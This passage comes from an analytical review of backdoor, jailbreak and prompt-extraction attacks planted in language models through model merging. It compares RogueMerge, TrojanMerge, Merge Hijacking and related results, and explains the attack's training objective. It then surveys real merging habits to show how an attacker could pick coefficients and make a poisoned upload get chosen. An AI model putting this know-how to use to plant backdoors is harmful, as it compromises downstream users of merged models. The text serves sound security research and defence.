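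TrojanMerge may be especially sensitive to random deletion because its effect depends on changes in two models adding up to a planned total. DARE deletes changes independently in each model. At a deletion rate of 0.8, both changes to a given weight survive 4% of the time, exactly one survives 32% of the time, and neither survives 64% of the time. Rescaling the surviving changes preserves the planned total on average, but the result for an individual weight can be far from it.

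This can't be the whole explanation, since the merged Mistral model gave harmful answers more than 63% of the time at every deletion rate. Li and colleagues also report only the rate of harmful answers in this test. A merged model too damaged to answer would score low too, so the 14.2% doesn't necessarily mean that heavy deletion made the model safe.

Trimming entries by size weakened the attack less than dropping them at random. When TIES kept only the largest 10% of entries, the Llama 3 merge still gave harmful answers 56.0% of the time. If entries are normally distributed, the largest 10% account for about 44% of the vector's squared length, more than twice the share of a random 20%.

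An attack's success may also depend on the kind of output it needs. One of RogueMerge's four attacks makes a model repeat its hidden system prompt (the operator's instructions) word for word. On prompts similar to those in training, this attack's success rate fell from 78% with task arithmetic to 64% with DARE, while jailbreaking's rose from 76% to 89%. Zhang and colleagues argue that backdoors and prompt extraction depend on precise changes to a few parts of the network, which interference easily disrupts, while jailbreaking needs only a broad shift in behaviour. The DARE results for prompt extraction and jailbreaking fit that account, but the backdoor's success on the attacker's own task did not fall, perhaps because it had more margin to withstand interference.

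### DELLA and jailbreaking

RogueMerge's jailbreaking results were weakest when the merging algorithm was DELLA. In the table, "familiar" prompts resemble those in the attacker's training data, and "unfamiliar" prompts come from other collections.

| Merging algorithm | Familiar prompts, % | Unfamiliar prompts, % | Unfamiliar prompts, honest merge, % | Increase due to the attack, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
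| Task arithmetic | 76 | 67.7 | 18.3 | 49.4 |
| TIES | 92 | 72.3 | 36.3 | 36.0 |
| DELLA | 54 | 61.3 | 20.3 | 41.0 |
| AIM | 87 | 71.7 | 33.0 | 38.7 |
| DARE | 89 | 66.3 | 26.7 | 39.6 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 80 | 72.3 | 32.0 | 40.3 |

The familiar set has 100 prompts, so a success rate of 54% has a standard error of about 5 points. The 22-point gap between DELLA and task arithmetic on those prompts is probably real, but the 6-point gap on unfamiliar prompts could be chance.

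Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to DELLA's sampling, which works row by row through each weight matrix and discards components the attack needs. Deleting mostly small entries should hurt jailbreaking if it depends on many small changes, but TIES also removes small entries, and it gave the best result on familiar prompts. DELLA doesn't weaken every attack either, since RogueMerge's backdoor worked every time with it, on both the attacker's task and the partners'. The cause must be more specific, perhaps the row-by-row ranking, but no experiment isolates it.

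The weakness also shrinks when the success rates are compared with those for merges that have no attacker. On unfamiliar prompts, jailbreaking attempts against these merges succeeded 18.3% of the time with task arithmetic and 36.3% with TIES. TIES has one of the highest success rates under attack, but the attack raises the rate least there. DELLA has the lowest rate under attack, but the attack raises it more than it does for four of the other algorithms. Some of the apparent success in transfer therefore comes from merged models that were already easier to jailbreak.

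### Merges that no attack has faced

BadMerging, LoBAM, Merge Hijacking, RogueMerge and TrojanMerge report no tests on spherical interpolation, layer stacking, evolutionary search or merges across architectures. Some of these untested methods are more similar to the tested algorithms than others.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) combines two models without using a base model or task vectors. *SimMerge* (2026), which presents a method for choosing a merge operator from similarity signals, describes how SLERP scales each layer's weights to length 1 and then moves along the arc between the two models. With equal shares and an angle $\varphi$ between the scaled weights $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$, the result is

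$$\hat\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\hat\theta_1 + \hat\theta_2}{2\cos(\varphi/2)}$$

Two models fine-tuned from the same base have weight vectors with almost the same direction. Even if each model moved by 12% of the length of the base weights, as R1-Distill did, and they moved in orthogonal directions, the denominator would be 1.993, compared with 2 for a plain average. SLERP therefore gives the uploader a coefficient of about 0.5. An attack that works with task arithmetic at a coefficient of 0.3 should work here too, although this is predicted from the arithmetic and has not been measured.

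The effect of stacking on a backdoor is harder to predict. A merger might take the first 16 layers from one model and the last 16 from another, so each layer has a coefficient of 1 for one model and 0 for the other. BadMerging prepares for coefficients of 0 and 1, but only when the same coefficient applies to the whole network. In a stack, half of the uploader's layers could be present unchanged but receive input from layers that someone else trained. A backdoor might survive if it is concentrated in the layers the merger kept, but might not if it is spread across the network. If the merger repeats layers, the result no longer has the same shape as the base model.

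Evolutionary search tries many merging recipes, keeps the ones that score best and varies them again. *RogueMerge* takes its example of a realistic victim from a paper on this technique, in which a team built a Japanese mathematics model from community models. But Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed recipes. With task arithmetic, merges containing the backdoored model scored 132% of the base model's performance on average, compared with 123% for benign merges. A search guided by ordinary benchmarks could therefore favour the attack by giving the malicious upload a larger coefficient.

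The formula does not cover merging across architectures, and Zhang and colleagues limit RogueMerge to models with the same architecture. They describe cross-architecture merging as a young field with few methods and leave it to future work. Their attack worked on several model families, including Qwen3 (79.2% backdoor success) and Granite 3.3-8B (100%), but each merge combined models from a single family.

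### From six algorithms to any algorithm

RogueMerge's results support the claim that its backdoor works with common algorithms that add task vectors to a shared base, at their usual settings, but not the broader claim that it works with any algorithm. Four of the six algorithms tested (TIES, DARE, DELLA and Breadcrumbs) differ from task arithmetic mainly in which entries they delete, so the tests with these four largely probe the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues also ran each algorithm at its default settings, and TrojanMerge's results with DARE show how far an attack's success rate can fall when the settings change.

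Combining the papers' results covers more algorithms, but it doesn't increase the number tested with each attack. BadMerging worked with RegMean and AdaMerging on image classifiers, where an optimised trigger made up for weaker trained weights. Merge Hijacking and RogueMerge have no such trigger, and neither paper tests RegMean or AdaMerging on language models. For attacks without an optimised trigger, testing data-driven coefficients or stacked layers would be more informative than testing a seventh algorithm that deletes entries.

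## Attacks trained on simulated merges

An attacker who can't find out how a merge will be done can still train for it. During training, the attacker scales the upload down, adds a stand-in for the partners and adjusts the weights until the attack works in that simulated merge. BadMerging does this for image classifiers. RogueMerge does it for language models, where earlier attacks often fail.

### Why generated text is a harder target

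A classifier picks the highest-scoring label from a fixed list, so small changes to its weights can shift the scores without changing the label. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Zhang and colleagues argue that small errors therefore compound, and that the outputs an attacker wants are only a small part of everything the model could write.

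If an attack needs an exact sequence of $k$ tokens, and the merged model gets each one right with probability $p$ when the earlier ones are right, the attack succeeds with probability

$$p^k$$

At $p = 0.95$, the probability of getting every token right is 95% for one token, 60% for ten and 8% for fifty. Extracting a system prompt word for word can require a long exact sequence, so its success rate should fall the most.

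Compounding probably isn't the main reason ordinary backdoors fail in merges, though. Yuan and colleagues tested a backdoor, trained with ordinary fine-tuning, that had to produce a single word. On all three base models, it worked every time in the uploaded model and never in the merged one. Errors have little room to build up in a single word, so the small coefficient is a better explanation, as it is for image classifiers.

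Yuan and colleagues also tested Merge Hijacking with longer outputs, and its success rate fell. Compounding would cause such a drop, but they say the merged models tended to stop writing before the output was complete because they had learned tasks with very short answers.

### Evidence from ownership fingerprints

Some model owners train a fingerprint, a secret input with a matching output, into their model so that they can recognise the model if somebody reuses it without permission. A fingerprint works like a harmless backdoor, and it has to survive merges that its maker doesn't control, just as an attacker's backdoor does.

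Fingerprints added by plain fine-tuning sometimes survive merging. Cong, He and colleagues (*Have You Merged My Model?*, 2024) fingerprinted a chat version of LLaMA-2-7B and merged it with a mathematics model. The fingerprint worked more than half the time in the merges that kept both models' skills. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (*MergePrint*, 2024) used the same fingerprinting method and the same two models, but fingerprinted the mathematics model. The fingerprint nearly vanished when that model's share of the merge was 50% or less.

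Whether a fingerprint survives a merge also depends on its type. In *DNF* (2026), the method from those two papers held up well in merges of Mistral models, while another, which uses natural-sounding prompts, had largely stopped working at a share of 0.5. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) put 1,024 fingerprints into one Llama-3.1-8B model, and more than 60% of them persisted in two-model merges at shares of 0.5 or more. Most of these successes come from shares well above the usual 0.3, so they don't contradict a score of 0% in a merge of four models.

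Yamabe and colleagues' own method, MergePrint, trains the fingerprint on a simulated merge, using the base model in place of the partners and fixing the coefficient at one low value. The owner could detect the fingerprint even when their model made up only 10% of a merge. The fingerprint also survived equal merges of six models, but with TIES it disappeared when a seventh, the Japanese-language model Swallow-7B, was added. The smaller share probably doesn't fully explain this, because the fingerprint had worked every time at a 10% share in a three-model TIES merge.

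So a simulated merge can help even if it covers only one coefficient and no partners. But a fingerprint only has to respond to inputs the owner chose in advance, while a backdoor has to respond to any prompt that contains the trigger, including prompts for tasks the attacker never trained on.

### RogueMerge's objective

RogueMerge averages over the coefficient and assumes the worst about the partners:

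$$\min_{\tau_u} \; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda_u \sim \mathcal{C}} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L\big(\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_u \tau_u + \epsilon\big) \Big]$$

The attacker controls only $\tau_u$, the uploader's task vector, which the formula adds to the base model's weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$. The coefficient $\lambda_u$ is drawn at random from $\mathcal{C}$, a distribution over values that mergers commonly use, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. The vector $\epsilon$, with one entry per weight, represents the partners' interference with the attack, and $\rho$ is the greatest length $\lVert \epsilon \rVert$ that the attacker prepares for. The attack loss $L$ is low when the simulated merge does what the attacker wants.

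For each coefficient, the inner part of the formula finds the interference that harms the attack most. The outer part then finds the task vector with the lowest average loss under that interference. Finding the exact worst case isn't feasible in a network this large, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it.

In the toy merge, the uploader had to change one weight by just over 1.67 to raise the merged weight by 0.5 at a coefficient of 0.3. If the partners might lower the merged weight by up to 0.1, the uploader has to contribute more than 0.6, which takes a change of just over 2.0. Each unit of change reduces the upload's usefulness by 10 points, so preparing for the partners reduces it by about three more.

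The full objective also rewards ordinary usefulness, both in the uploaded model and in the simulated merge, so training for a merge can help preserve the uploader's legitimate skill as well as the backdoor. This may explain why merges containing the backdoored model scored higher on average than merges without it. With task arithmetic, most of the gain was in instruction following, the attacker's own task, where the score rose from 29.7 to 36.3. Mathematics rose by only one point, and the multilingual score fell slightly.

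### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Adding random noise to the weights would be a simpler way to imitate unknown partners. The trouble is that almost all random noise misses the directions that matter. For a short $\epsilon$, the attack loss changes by roughly

$$g \cdot \epsilon$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The worst $\epsilon$ of length $\rho$ points along $g$ and raises the loss by $\rho \lVert g \rVert$. With $d$ weights, a random vector of the same length typically changes it by only

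$$\frac{\rho \lVert g \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. For the roughly 60 million weights in RogueMerge's LoRA fine-tunes, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 7,700. Random noise would have to be thousands of times longer to do the same damage to the attack, and noise on that scale would probably ruin the rest of the model.

Research on noise in a classifier's inputs has found the same gap. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example of a linear classifier with 2,500 input dimensions that is at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to worst-case noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries don't curve too sharply. It also finds that noise that is worst-case within a limited set of directions does more damage than random noise but less than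 fully worst-case noise.

Real partners probably lie between random noise and worst-case noise. Suppose, for illustration, that a partner's cosine with the direction that harms the attack most is 0.006, the average reported for jailbreaking vectors. The partner would do 0.6% of the damage done by the worst vector of the same length, but far more than a typical random vector of that length. Random noise would therefore underestimate the partner's damage, while worst-case noise as long as its whole task vector would greatly overestimate it. RogueMerge uses noise in the worst direction but limits its length.

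The experiments support training against worst-case interference. With random noise instead, system prompt extraction succeeded less than 30% of the time, whether or not the noise was limited in length, compared with 78% for the full attack. Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing methods for making a model robust to weight changes, which lowered jailbreaking success by 38.3% and 30.3%. Those methods protect the uploaded model at full strength, not the scaled-down version that enters a merge, so their weaker results don't show how much the worst-case step contributes on its own.

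### What the bound leaves out

The simulated merge contains the base model, the scaled upload and a short vector $\epsilon$, but no partner's full task vector. Zhang and colleagues justify this omission by near-orthogonality, which doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive. The partners can also change which direction is most harmful, so an attacker who prepares for the worst direction near the base model may not be prepared for the worst one in the real merge.

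The length $\rho$ is also a guess. It stays fixed when a merger adds partners or raises their coefficients, although the real interference usually grows. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to survive some interference beyond $\rho$, because this kind of training favours weights around which the attack loss stays flat. Attack success levelled off at larger values of $\rho$, which suggests that their value was large enough for the merges they tested, but a merge with more interference could need a larger one.

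The worst-case step doesn't guarantee how often the attack will survive a merge either. The paper's theorem only bounds an approximation error in the part of the training that deals with unfamiliar prompts.

### Results and ablation

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on merges of four LLaMA-3-8B models, adding a fifth, safety-tuned model for the jailbreaking tests. Each cell below gives the success rate, in per cent, on familiar and then unfamiliar prompts when the models are merged with task arithmetic. For backdoors, the unfamiliar prompts come from the partners' tasks. Prompt injection hides instructions in a prompt to override the original ones.

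| Method | Backdoor | Jailbreaking | Prompt extraction | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest merge | 0 / 0 | 3 / 18.3 | 9 / 6 | 33 / 34 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 / 0 | 4 / 41.7 | 10 / 13.5 | 46 / 42 |
| Merge Hijacking | 0 / 0 | 3 / 40.3 | 16 / 20 | 46 / 43.5 |
| LoBAM | 13 / 38.7 | 22 / 55.7 | 34 / 33.5 | 45 / 46 |
| RogueMerge, simulated merging only | – | 42 / 61 | 63 / 71.5 | – |
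| RogueMerge, complete | 100 / 99 | 76 / 67.7 | 78 / 78 | 53 / 47 |

The backdoor results are the clearest. Backdoors planted by plain fine-tuning or Merge Hijacking worked every time in the uploaded model but never in the merged one, while RogueMerge's backdoor almost always survived the merge.

Plain fine-tuning does better at jailbreaking. It raised the success rate on unfamiliar prompts from 18.3% to 41.7% without any preparation for the merge. On those prompts, simulated merging accounts for less than half of RogueMerge's gain over the honest merge.

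On familiar prompts, simulated merging raised jailbreaking success from 4% to 42%. RogueMerge then adds distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares the attack for the worst collection of prompts within a certain distance of the attacker's examples. This raised success on familiar prompts by another 34 points, to 76%, but added only about 7 points on unfamiliar ones, even though the technique is meant for prompts the attacker hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues explain that it covers variations close to the training examples, which include more of the new prompts from a familiar source than from an unfamiliar one.

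The ablation treats simulated merging as a single component, although it includes the average over coefficients, the worst-case interference and the reward for usefulness in the merge. It therefore doesn't show how much each part contributes to the 38-point gain. There is no corresponding ablation for backdoors, where the difference from plain fine-tuning is largest.

For prompt injection, RogueMerge beats plain fine-tuning by only 5 to 7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which often can't carry out the injected task correctly even when it attempts it. They cite higher success on the more capable Qwen-2.5-7B, at 57% on familiar prompts and 56.5% on unfamiliar ones. But honest merges of Qwen models were also easier to attack. RogueMerge raised success rates above those of the honest merges by about 23 and 13 points on Qwen, compared with 20 and 13 on LLaMA-3-8B,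 so this is weak evidence for their explanation.

An attacker can try more than once to extract a hidden system prompt. With five attempts, RogueMerge's success rate rose from 78% to 87% on familiar prompts and reached 93.5% on unfamiliar ones. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the five would succeed more than 99.9% of the time, so the attack must fail repeatedly on some system prompts.

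### Merges beyond the simulation

RogueMerge's success falls as the merger adds more tasks. Averaged over all prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 88% in the smallest merge to 69.8% in the default merge of four tasks and 63.8% with five. As with BadMerging, interference from the partners explains this decline better than the dilution of each model's influence that Zhang and colleagues propose, because the uploader's coefficient stays the same. Replacing one or more partners with models for other tasks made little difference.

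They also kept the attacker's coefficient fixed and drew the partners' coefficients at random from several ranges. Success rates again cover all prompts.

| Partners' coefficients | Backdoor success, % | Jailbreaking success, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 99.3 | 74.0 |
| 0.3 (default) | 99.3 | 69.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 99.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 85.5 | 65.8 |

The backdoor hardly changes until the partners' coefficients exceed 0.4, then loses about 14 points. This pattern fits a backdoor that can withstand some interference but weakens when there is more. Jailbreaking falls more gradually. However, Zhang and colleagues kept the safety-tuned partner's coefficient fixed in the jailbreaking tests. Raising it would strengthen the partner most likely to counteract the attack, but these tests don't measure the effect.

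The simulation also assumes that the attacker has the right base model. In the checkpoint-mismatch test, which lowered backdoor success from 99.3% to 84.3%, the partners came from a further-trained model called AstroLLaMA. Call the difference between the two sets of base weights $s$. If the merger computes every task vector from the original base, each partner's vector includes $s$, and three partners with coefficients of 0.3 add

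$$3 \times 0.3\,s = 0.9\,s$$

If the merger instead starts from AstroLLaMA, which contains all of $s$, the uploader's task vector includes $-s$. A coefficient of 0.3 then leaves $0.7\,s$ in the merged model. In both cases the merged model contains most of the additional pre-training, which the attacker had not prepared for.

The backdoor still usually worked, which is good evidence that RogueMerge can tolerate some changes outside its simulation. Jailbreaking hardly changed, perhaps because it needs a broad shift in behaviour, which is less sensitive to the exact starting weights.

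### Why Merge Hijacking scores 100% in one paper and 0% in another

Results for Merge Hijacking conflict under other merging algorithms as well as task arithmetic. On LLaMA-3-8B, Yuan and colleagues report that the backdoor succeeds 92% to 100% of the time, while Zhang and colleagues report 0%. Each group tested four merging algorithms. Their tests differ in the tasks, the amount of training, and the attacker's output and extra data.

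| | Yuan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged tasks | Three short classification tasks | Instruction following, mathematics, multilingual questions and medicine |
| Training examples per task | 500 | 20,000 |
| Output the attacker wants | One word | A web address |
| Extra data for building the backdoor | A mixture of four public datasets | One dataset from another task |
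| Success before merging | 100% | 100% |
| Success after merging by task arithmetic | 100% | 0% |

The coefficient can't explain the gap, because it was close to 0.3 in both cases. The extra data alone probably can't explain it, because attack success stayed above 86% when Yuan and colleagues used only one public dataset, though they tested only short classification tasks.

Harder tasks don't necessarily defeat the attack. It worked more than 90% of the time when Yuan and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a coding model, but that merge had only one partner, which probably gave the upload a larger share. The longer output may also have contributed, since Merge Hijacking's success fell with output length in their own tests.

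How Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the attack could matter more. Merge Hijacking thins out its backdoor vector before adding it to the base model, and when Yuan and colleagues removed that step, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 34%. Zhang and colleagues don't mention thinning when they describe their version, but they write that they kept the attack's core mechanism and original settings, so they may have included the step and left it out of the summary.

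Those original settings might not suit the new merges. Merge Hijacking uses one fixed amplification, and in Yuan and colleagues' tests, increasing it by less than a factor of two raised success on the attacker's own task from zero to almost 100%. Zhang and colleagues searched for a suitable amplification when they adapted LoBAM, but kept Merge Hijacking's original value. They report that further tuning brought only marginal gains. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they don't give the values they tried.

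The comparison with other attacks also suggests that amplification matters. LoBAM did much worse than Merge Hijacking in Yuan and colleagues' tests at the smaller amplification, but it did better than Merge Hijacking in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The rebuilt Merge Hijacking performed almost exactly like plain fine-tuning on three of the four attacks, as if its amplified component had contributed very little.

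The two papers therefore show that Merge Hijacking can survive merges of lightly trained classification models and some merges with published models, but that its fixed settings do not reliably carry over to other merges. The 0% result doesn't show that the original attack would fail on Zhang and colleagues' tasks. To find out, someone would have to run Yuan and colleagues' original procedure on those merges, then change the output, data and amplification one at a time.

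*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted Merge Hijacking to produce harmful answers and measured success rates of 0% to 47% after merging. This third test adds little to the comparison, because the adapted attack reached only 2.5% to 48% in the uploaded models before merging, so the low rates afterward don't show that merging caused the failure. The paper's main finding is that a model that looks safe on its own can make a merge unsafe, even when its maker has never seen the other models.

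## How people merge models in practice

RogueMerge draws its simulated coefficients from a range commonly used by people who merge models, so its usefulness to an attacker depends on how they merge models in practice. Much of this is public because they often publish both the merged model and the recipe.

### How common merging is

Most open merging takes place on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site has over 1.5 million models and gains more than 100,000 every month. Few of these models are merges. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models and found merges "considerably more rare" than fine-tuning, adapters (small sets of add-on weights) and quantization (compression to less precise numbers).

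Merged models are hard to count reliably because the site depends on uploaders to say where a model came from. Fewer than 30% of models name a parent, according to Horwitz and colleagues. Some merges also lack the tag that marks them as merges. In *Add merge tag*, ThiloteE complained to one uploader about having to filter such models out of a leaderboard by hand. Chen and colleagues count over 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone, and the true number is probably higher.

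Merges are much more visible on leaderboards. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were produced directly by merging. TianPan.co's *Model Merging in Production* (2026), an engineer's blog post, reports that merges held almost all the top places by early 2024.

Merging may help less than those rankings suggest. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* took 12 public checkpoints for each of four base models and merged random subsets of them. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, and its average gain was generally below 1%. Someone who makes a thousand merges and submits the best one will do better than that, partly by luck. People do work at this scale; for example, the merge *TheTop 7B DPO S2 v0.2* belongs to a collection of 1,292.

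Merging is also about 35 times more common among language models than among image models, as Horwitz and colleagues found. BadMerging has the most detailed experiments of any attack on merging, but it targets image models, which people seldom merge. There is less evidence for the attacks on language-model merges.

### A few bases in many versions

An uploader has to pick a base model that other people will also use, and the choice is fairly easy. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 of its 109,211 models (90%) to 161 bases.

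The most popular base models change, though. The leaderboard merges of early 2024 typically combined two or three versions of Mistral-7B, according to TianPan.co. By 2026 the Qwen family was the most popular. It had 151,448 derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama, and gained roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. These figures include fine-tunes and compressed copies, so they show which bases are popular but not how many merges there are.

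"Qwen" also covers many possible bases. The family includes many sizes and generations, and weights from models of different sizes can't be added together. Even a single size usually comes in a plain version and an instruction-tuned one, and someone merging models may use either as the base. The supply-chain study found that 42.8% of the models that other people fine-tuned had already been fine-tuned from another model. A model fine-tuned from the original release can therefore easily end up in a merge built on a descendant of that release, the kind of mismatch that weakened RogueMerge's backdoor by 15 points.

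Models that share a base don't always merge well either. *MergeBench* (2025) gives the example of CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat, which both come from Llama 2 but lose a lot of performance when merged. Someone who tries such a combination will probably discard the result, along with any backdoor in it.

### How many models go into a merge

Most merges seem to combine only a few models. According to the documentation of Arcee AI's *mergekit*, the standard merging tool, spherical interpolation (SLERP) accepts exactly two models. The tutorial *model merging* recommends SLERP for two models and TIES or DARE-TIES (DARE followed by TIES) for three or more.

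Larger merges can also go badly wrong. *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher–Rao Manifold* (2026) merged increasing numbers of models and averaged their scores over five benchmarks:

| Models merged | DARE-TIES | SLERP (a multi-model version above two) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.399 |
| 4 | 0.437 | 0.466 |
| 5 | 0.238 | 0.239 |
| 8 | 0.244 | 0.243 |

With five models, both methods score less than half of what they score with two. Someone who saw this drop would go back to merging two or three.

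The in-the-wild study found the opposite for task arithmetic, which improved steadily from two models to twelve. The two studies used different checkpoints, methods and settings, so the point at which a merge collapses probably depends on all of these. Some hobbyists do build large merges. OpenRouter's *Toppy M 7B (nitro)* page lists six ingredients "and many others" for MythoMist 7B. Two or three models is a good guess for the size of a community merge, but an uploader can't rely on it.

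### Algorithms and coefficients in public recipes

The mergekit documentation lists 15 types of merging method, and users can configure most of them differently for each layer. Many people keep the suggested values, however. *Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (2025) used the settings recommended by each method's inventors, or else mergekit's defaults, on the grounds that tuning them would amount to overfitting the benchmarks. By default, PaddlePaddle's merging tool uses linear merging and weights the models equally.

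Published recipes give more detail. Merge Crew, a group on Hugging Face, gives an example recipe for adding a Norwegian model to another Mistral-based model. The tutorial *LLM Model Merging and Weight-Space Composition* includes one for merging two "Wizard" models. *MoD* (2024), which proposes a new merging method, lists the settings of the merges it compares.

| Source of the recipe | Algorithm | Fine-tuned model's coefficient |
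| --- | --- | --- |
| PaddlePaddle, default | Linear | 0.5 with two models, 0.33 with three |
| PaddlePaddle, default for SLERP | SLERP | 0.5 |
| Merge Crew | DARE-TIES | 0.6 |
| *LLM Model Merging and Weight-Space Composition* | DARE-TIES | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| *model merging* | DARE-TIES | 0.5 |
| *MoD* | Linear and DARE | 0.1 for the mathematics model |
| *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* | Task arithmetic | 1.0 |
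| *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* | TIES | 0.05 with two models, 0.008 with twelve |

The last row follows from the paper's formula, which multiplies the combined vectors by 0.1 and divides by the number of models. These few recipes are not a representative sample, and the tutorials only show what a beginner might copy.

Most tool defaults and community recipes use coefficients between 0.33 and 0.6. Zhang and colleagues tested RogueMerge only up to 0.4, so an attacker may often get a larger coefficient in a two-model hobbyist merge than in those tests. When fingerprints added by plain fine-tuning survived merging, the fingerprinted model's share was mostly 0.5 or more. A fairly ordinary backdoor might therefore survive some of these merges, although nobody has tested backdoors on a representative set of them.

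Zhang and colleagues left out coefficients like 0.1 because they considered them rarely used, but *MoD* gives its mathematics model a coefficient of 0.1. This may be because Qwen's mathematics models went through a lot of additional training, and a larger share could disrupt the merged model's other skills. The in-the-wild study's TIES setting is even lower, at 0.008. At that value, a backdoor with a fixed trigger word would almost certainly disappear, but so would nearly everything else the upload contributes. The study's TIES merges scored about the same as the base model.

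Merge Crew and the "Wizard" tutorial both set DARE-TIES to keep 53% of each task vector's entries. Such an unusual number suggests that people copy recipes from one another. This setting also suits an attacker, because deleting 47% of the entries adds about half as much noise as deleting 80%, the rate at which TrojanMerge's success on Llama 3 collapsed.

One algorithm in mergekit, Model Stock, works out the coefficient from the angles between the models. Suppose that a merge contains $N$ models and that $\cos\theta$ is the average cosine similarity of their task vectors. Dividing the formula in the in-the-wild study by $N$ gives each model's coefficient:

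$$\lambda = \frac{\cos\theta}{1 + (N-1)\cos\theta}$$

Model Stock gives each of three models a coefficient of about 0.045 when their cosine is 0.05, roughly what fine-tuning for different tasks produces, and 0.26 when they are trained on the same task and their cosine is 0.55. It therefore gives very little weight to models specialized in unrelated skills. An attack that relies on orthogonality to avoid interference from its partners would also receive a tiny coefficient, because that orthogonality keeps the cosine low. None of the attack papers covered so far tests Model Stock.

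### An attacker's guess

Suppose that in early 2024 an attacker fine-tunes Mistral-7B for mathematics and wants to predict how the community would typically merge it. From the leaderboards and recipes, the attacker could reasonably guess that someone will use mergekit to combine it with one or two other Mistral-7B fine-tunes, choose SLERP or DARE-TIES, and give the attacker's model a coefficient between 0.33 and 0.6.

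This guess fits PaddlePaddle's defaults, Merge Crew's recipe and both tutorials, but not *MoD* or the in-the-wild study. Guessing too low is probably harmless for the attacker, since a larger coefficient usually strengthens the backdoor, but guessing too high can make the attack fail.

The toy merge from earlier shows how much the guess matters. In that merge, the upload's change to one weight, multiplied by the coefficient, had to exceed 0.5, and each unit of change lowered the uploaded model's usefulness by 10 points.

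| Smallest coefficient the attacker prepares for | Change needed (just over) | Usefulness lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 15 points |
| 0.1 | 5 | 50 points |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100 points |

An attacker who relies on the public recipes gives up 15 points. Preparing for *MoD* as well would mean giving up 50, and preparing for the smallest TIES merges in the in-the-wild study would make the upload worthless. An attacker who knows how most people merge can therefore ignore unusual merges and publish a more attractive model.

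Partners are harder to guess, but the number of possibilities may still be manageable. *MERGE³* (2025), a method for searching merge recipes on consumer graphics cards, lists 27 public Mistral-7B fine-tunes as its candidates. If someone merged the upload with one or two of these models, there would be 378 possible combinations (27 single partners and 351 pairs). Mergekit runs on an ordinary processor, so somebody could build them all. But people can choose models outside the list, and probably would if they wanted an unusual skill.

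Public repositories offer better information than a handful of recipes. Mergekit generates a description of each merge for the user to publish, and many repositories include the full recipe file, as mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq* does. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parents of merged models are often known for this reason, even though most uploaders don't document where their models came from. Anyone could collect these files and count how often each algorithm and coefficient occurs. The counts would give an attacker the probability distribution needed to average over merging configurations. Defenders could use the same data to test attacks on merges that people really make.

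An uploader has "no knowledge of the merge" only in the sense that they don't know the details of a particular merge. They can know quite well how people usually merge models, though those habits may change before somebody downloads the model.

### Whether anyone picks the upload

All of this assumes that someone merging models chooses the malicious one. The chance of that is the least studied number in this field, and for a random upload it is very small. A Hugging Face analysis summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of all downloads. On average, a repository in that group gets about 8,000 times as many downloads as one outside it.

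An attacker wouldn't publish a random model, however. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that documentation was the most consistent difference between them. The popular models examined by hand had long descriptions, usually with code examples and links to papers. Good documentation may not be what makes a model popular, but it is easy to write, so people merging models can't use it to judge an uploader's intentions. A model also doesn't have to come from a company to be widely downloaded. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and groups without a clear geographic base account for about half of all downloads.

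Many people who merge models choose them by benchmark score. The description of *TheTop 7B DPO S2 v0.2* calls it a merge of "top 7B models". NVIDIA describes a more careful procedure, which ranks candidates by performance on the desired task, merges the best two, then tries adding the others in order, keeping each only if the merge improves. This protects against weak models, but a backdoored model that is good at the task still passes, because ordinary test questions don't contain the trigger.

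The evolutionary method from Akiba and colleagues, summarised in *Arcee's MergeKit*, automatically searches for ways to mix the weights and for routes through the layers of different models. *AutoMerge* (2026) also automates the search for a merge. Conventional coefficients are a poorer guide to what these tools will select, since they may choose values that nobody would have chosen by hand. But a person still has to assemble the pool of candidates. If a search picked three of 27 candidates at random, each would have an 11% chance of being included. A real search favours models that score well, so an attacker can improve those odds by building a strong model.

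An attacker who doesn't care which merger takes the bait has many chances. If each of $M$ merges includes the upload independently with probability $q$, the probability that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-q)^M$$

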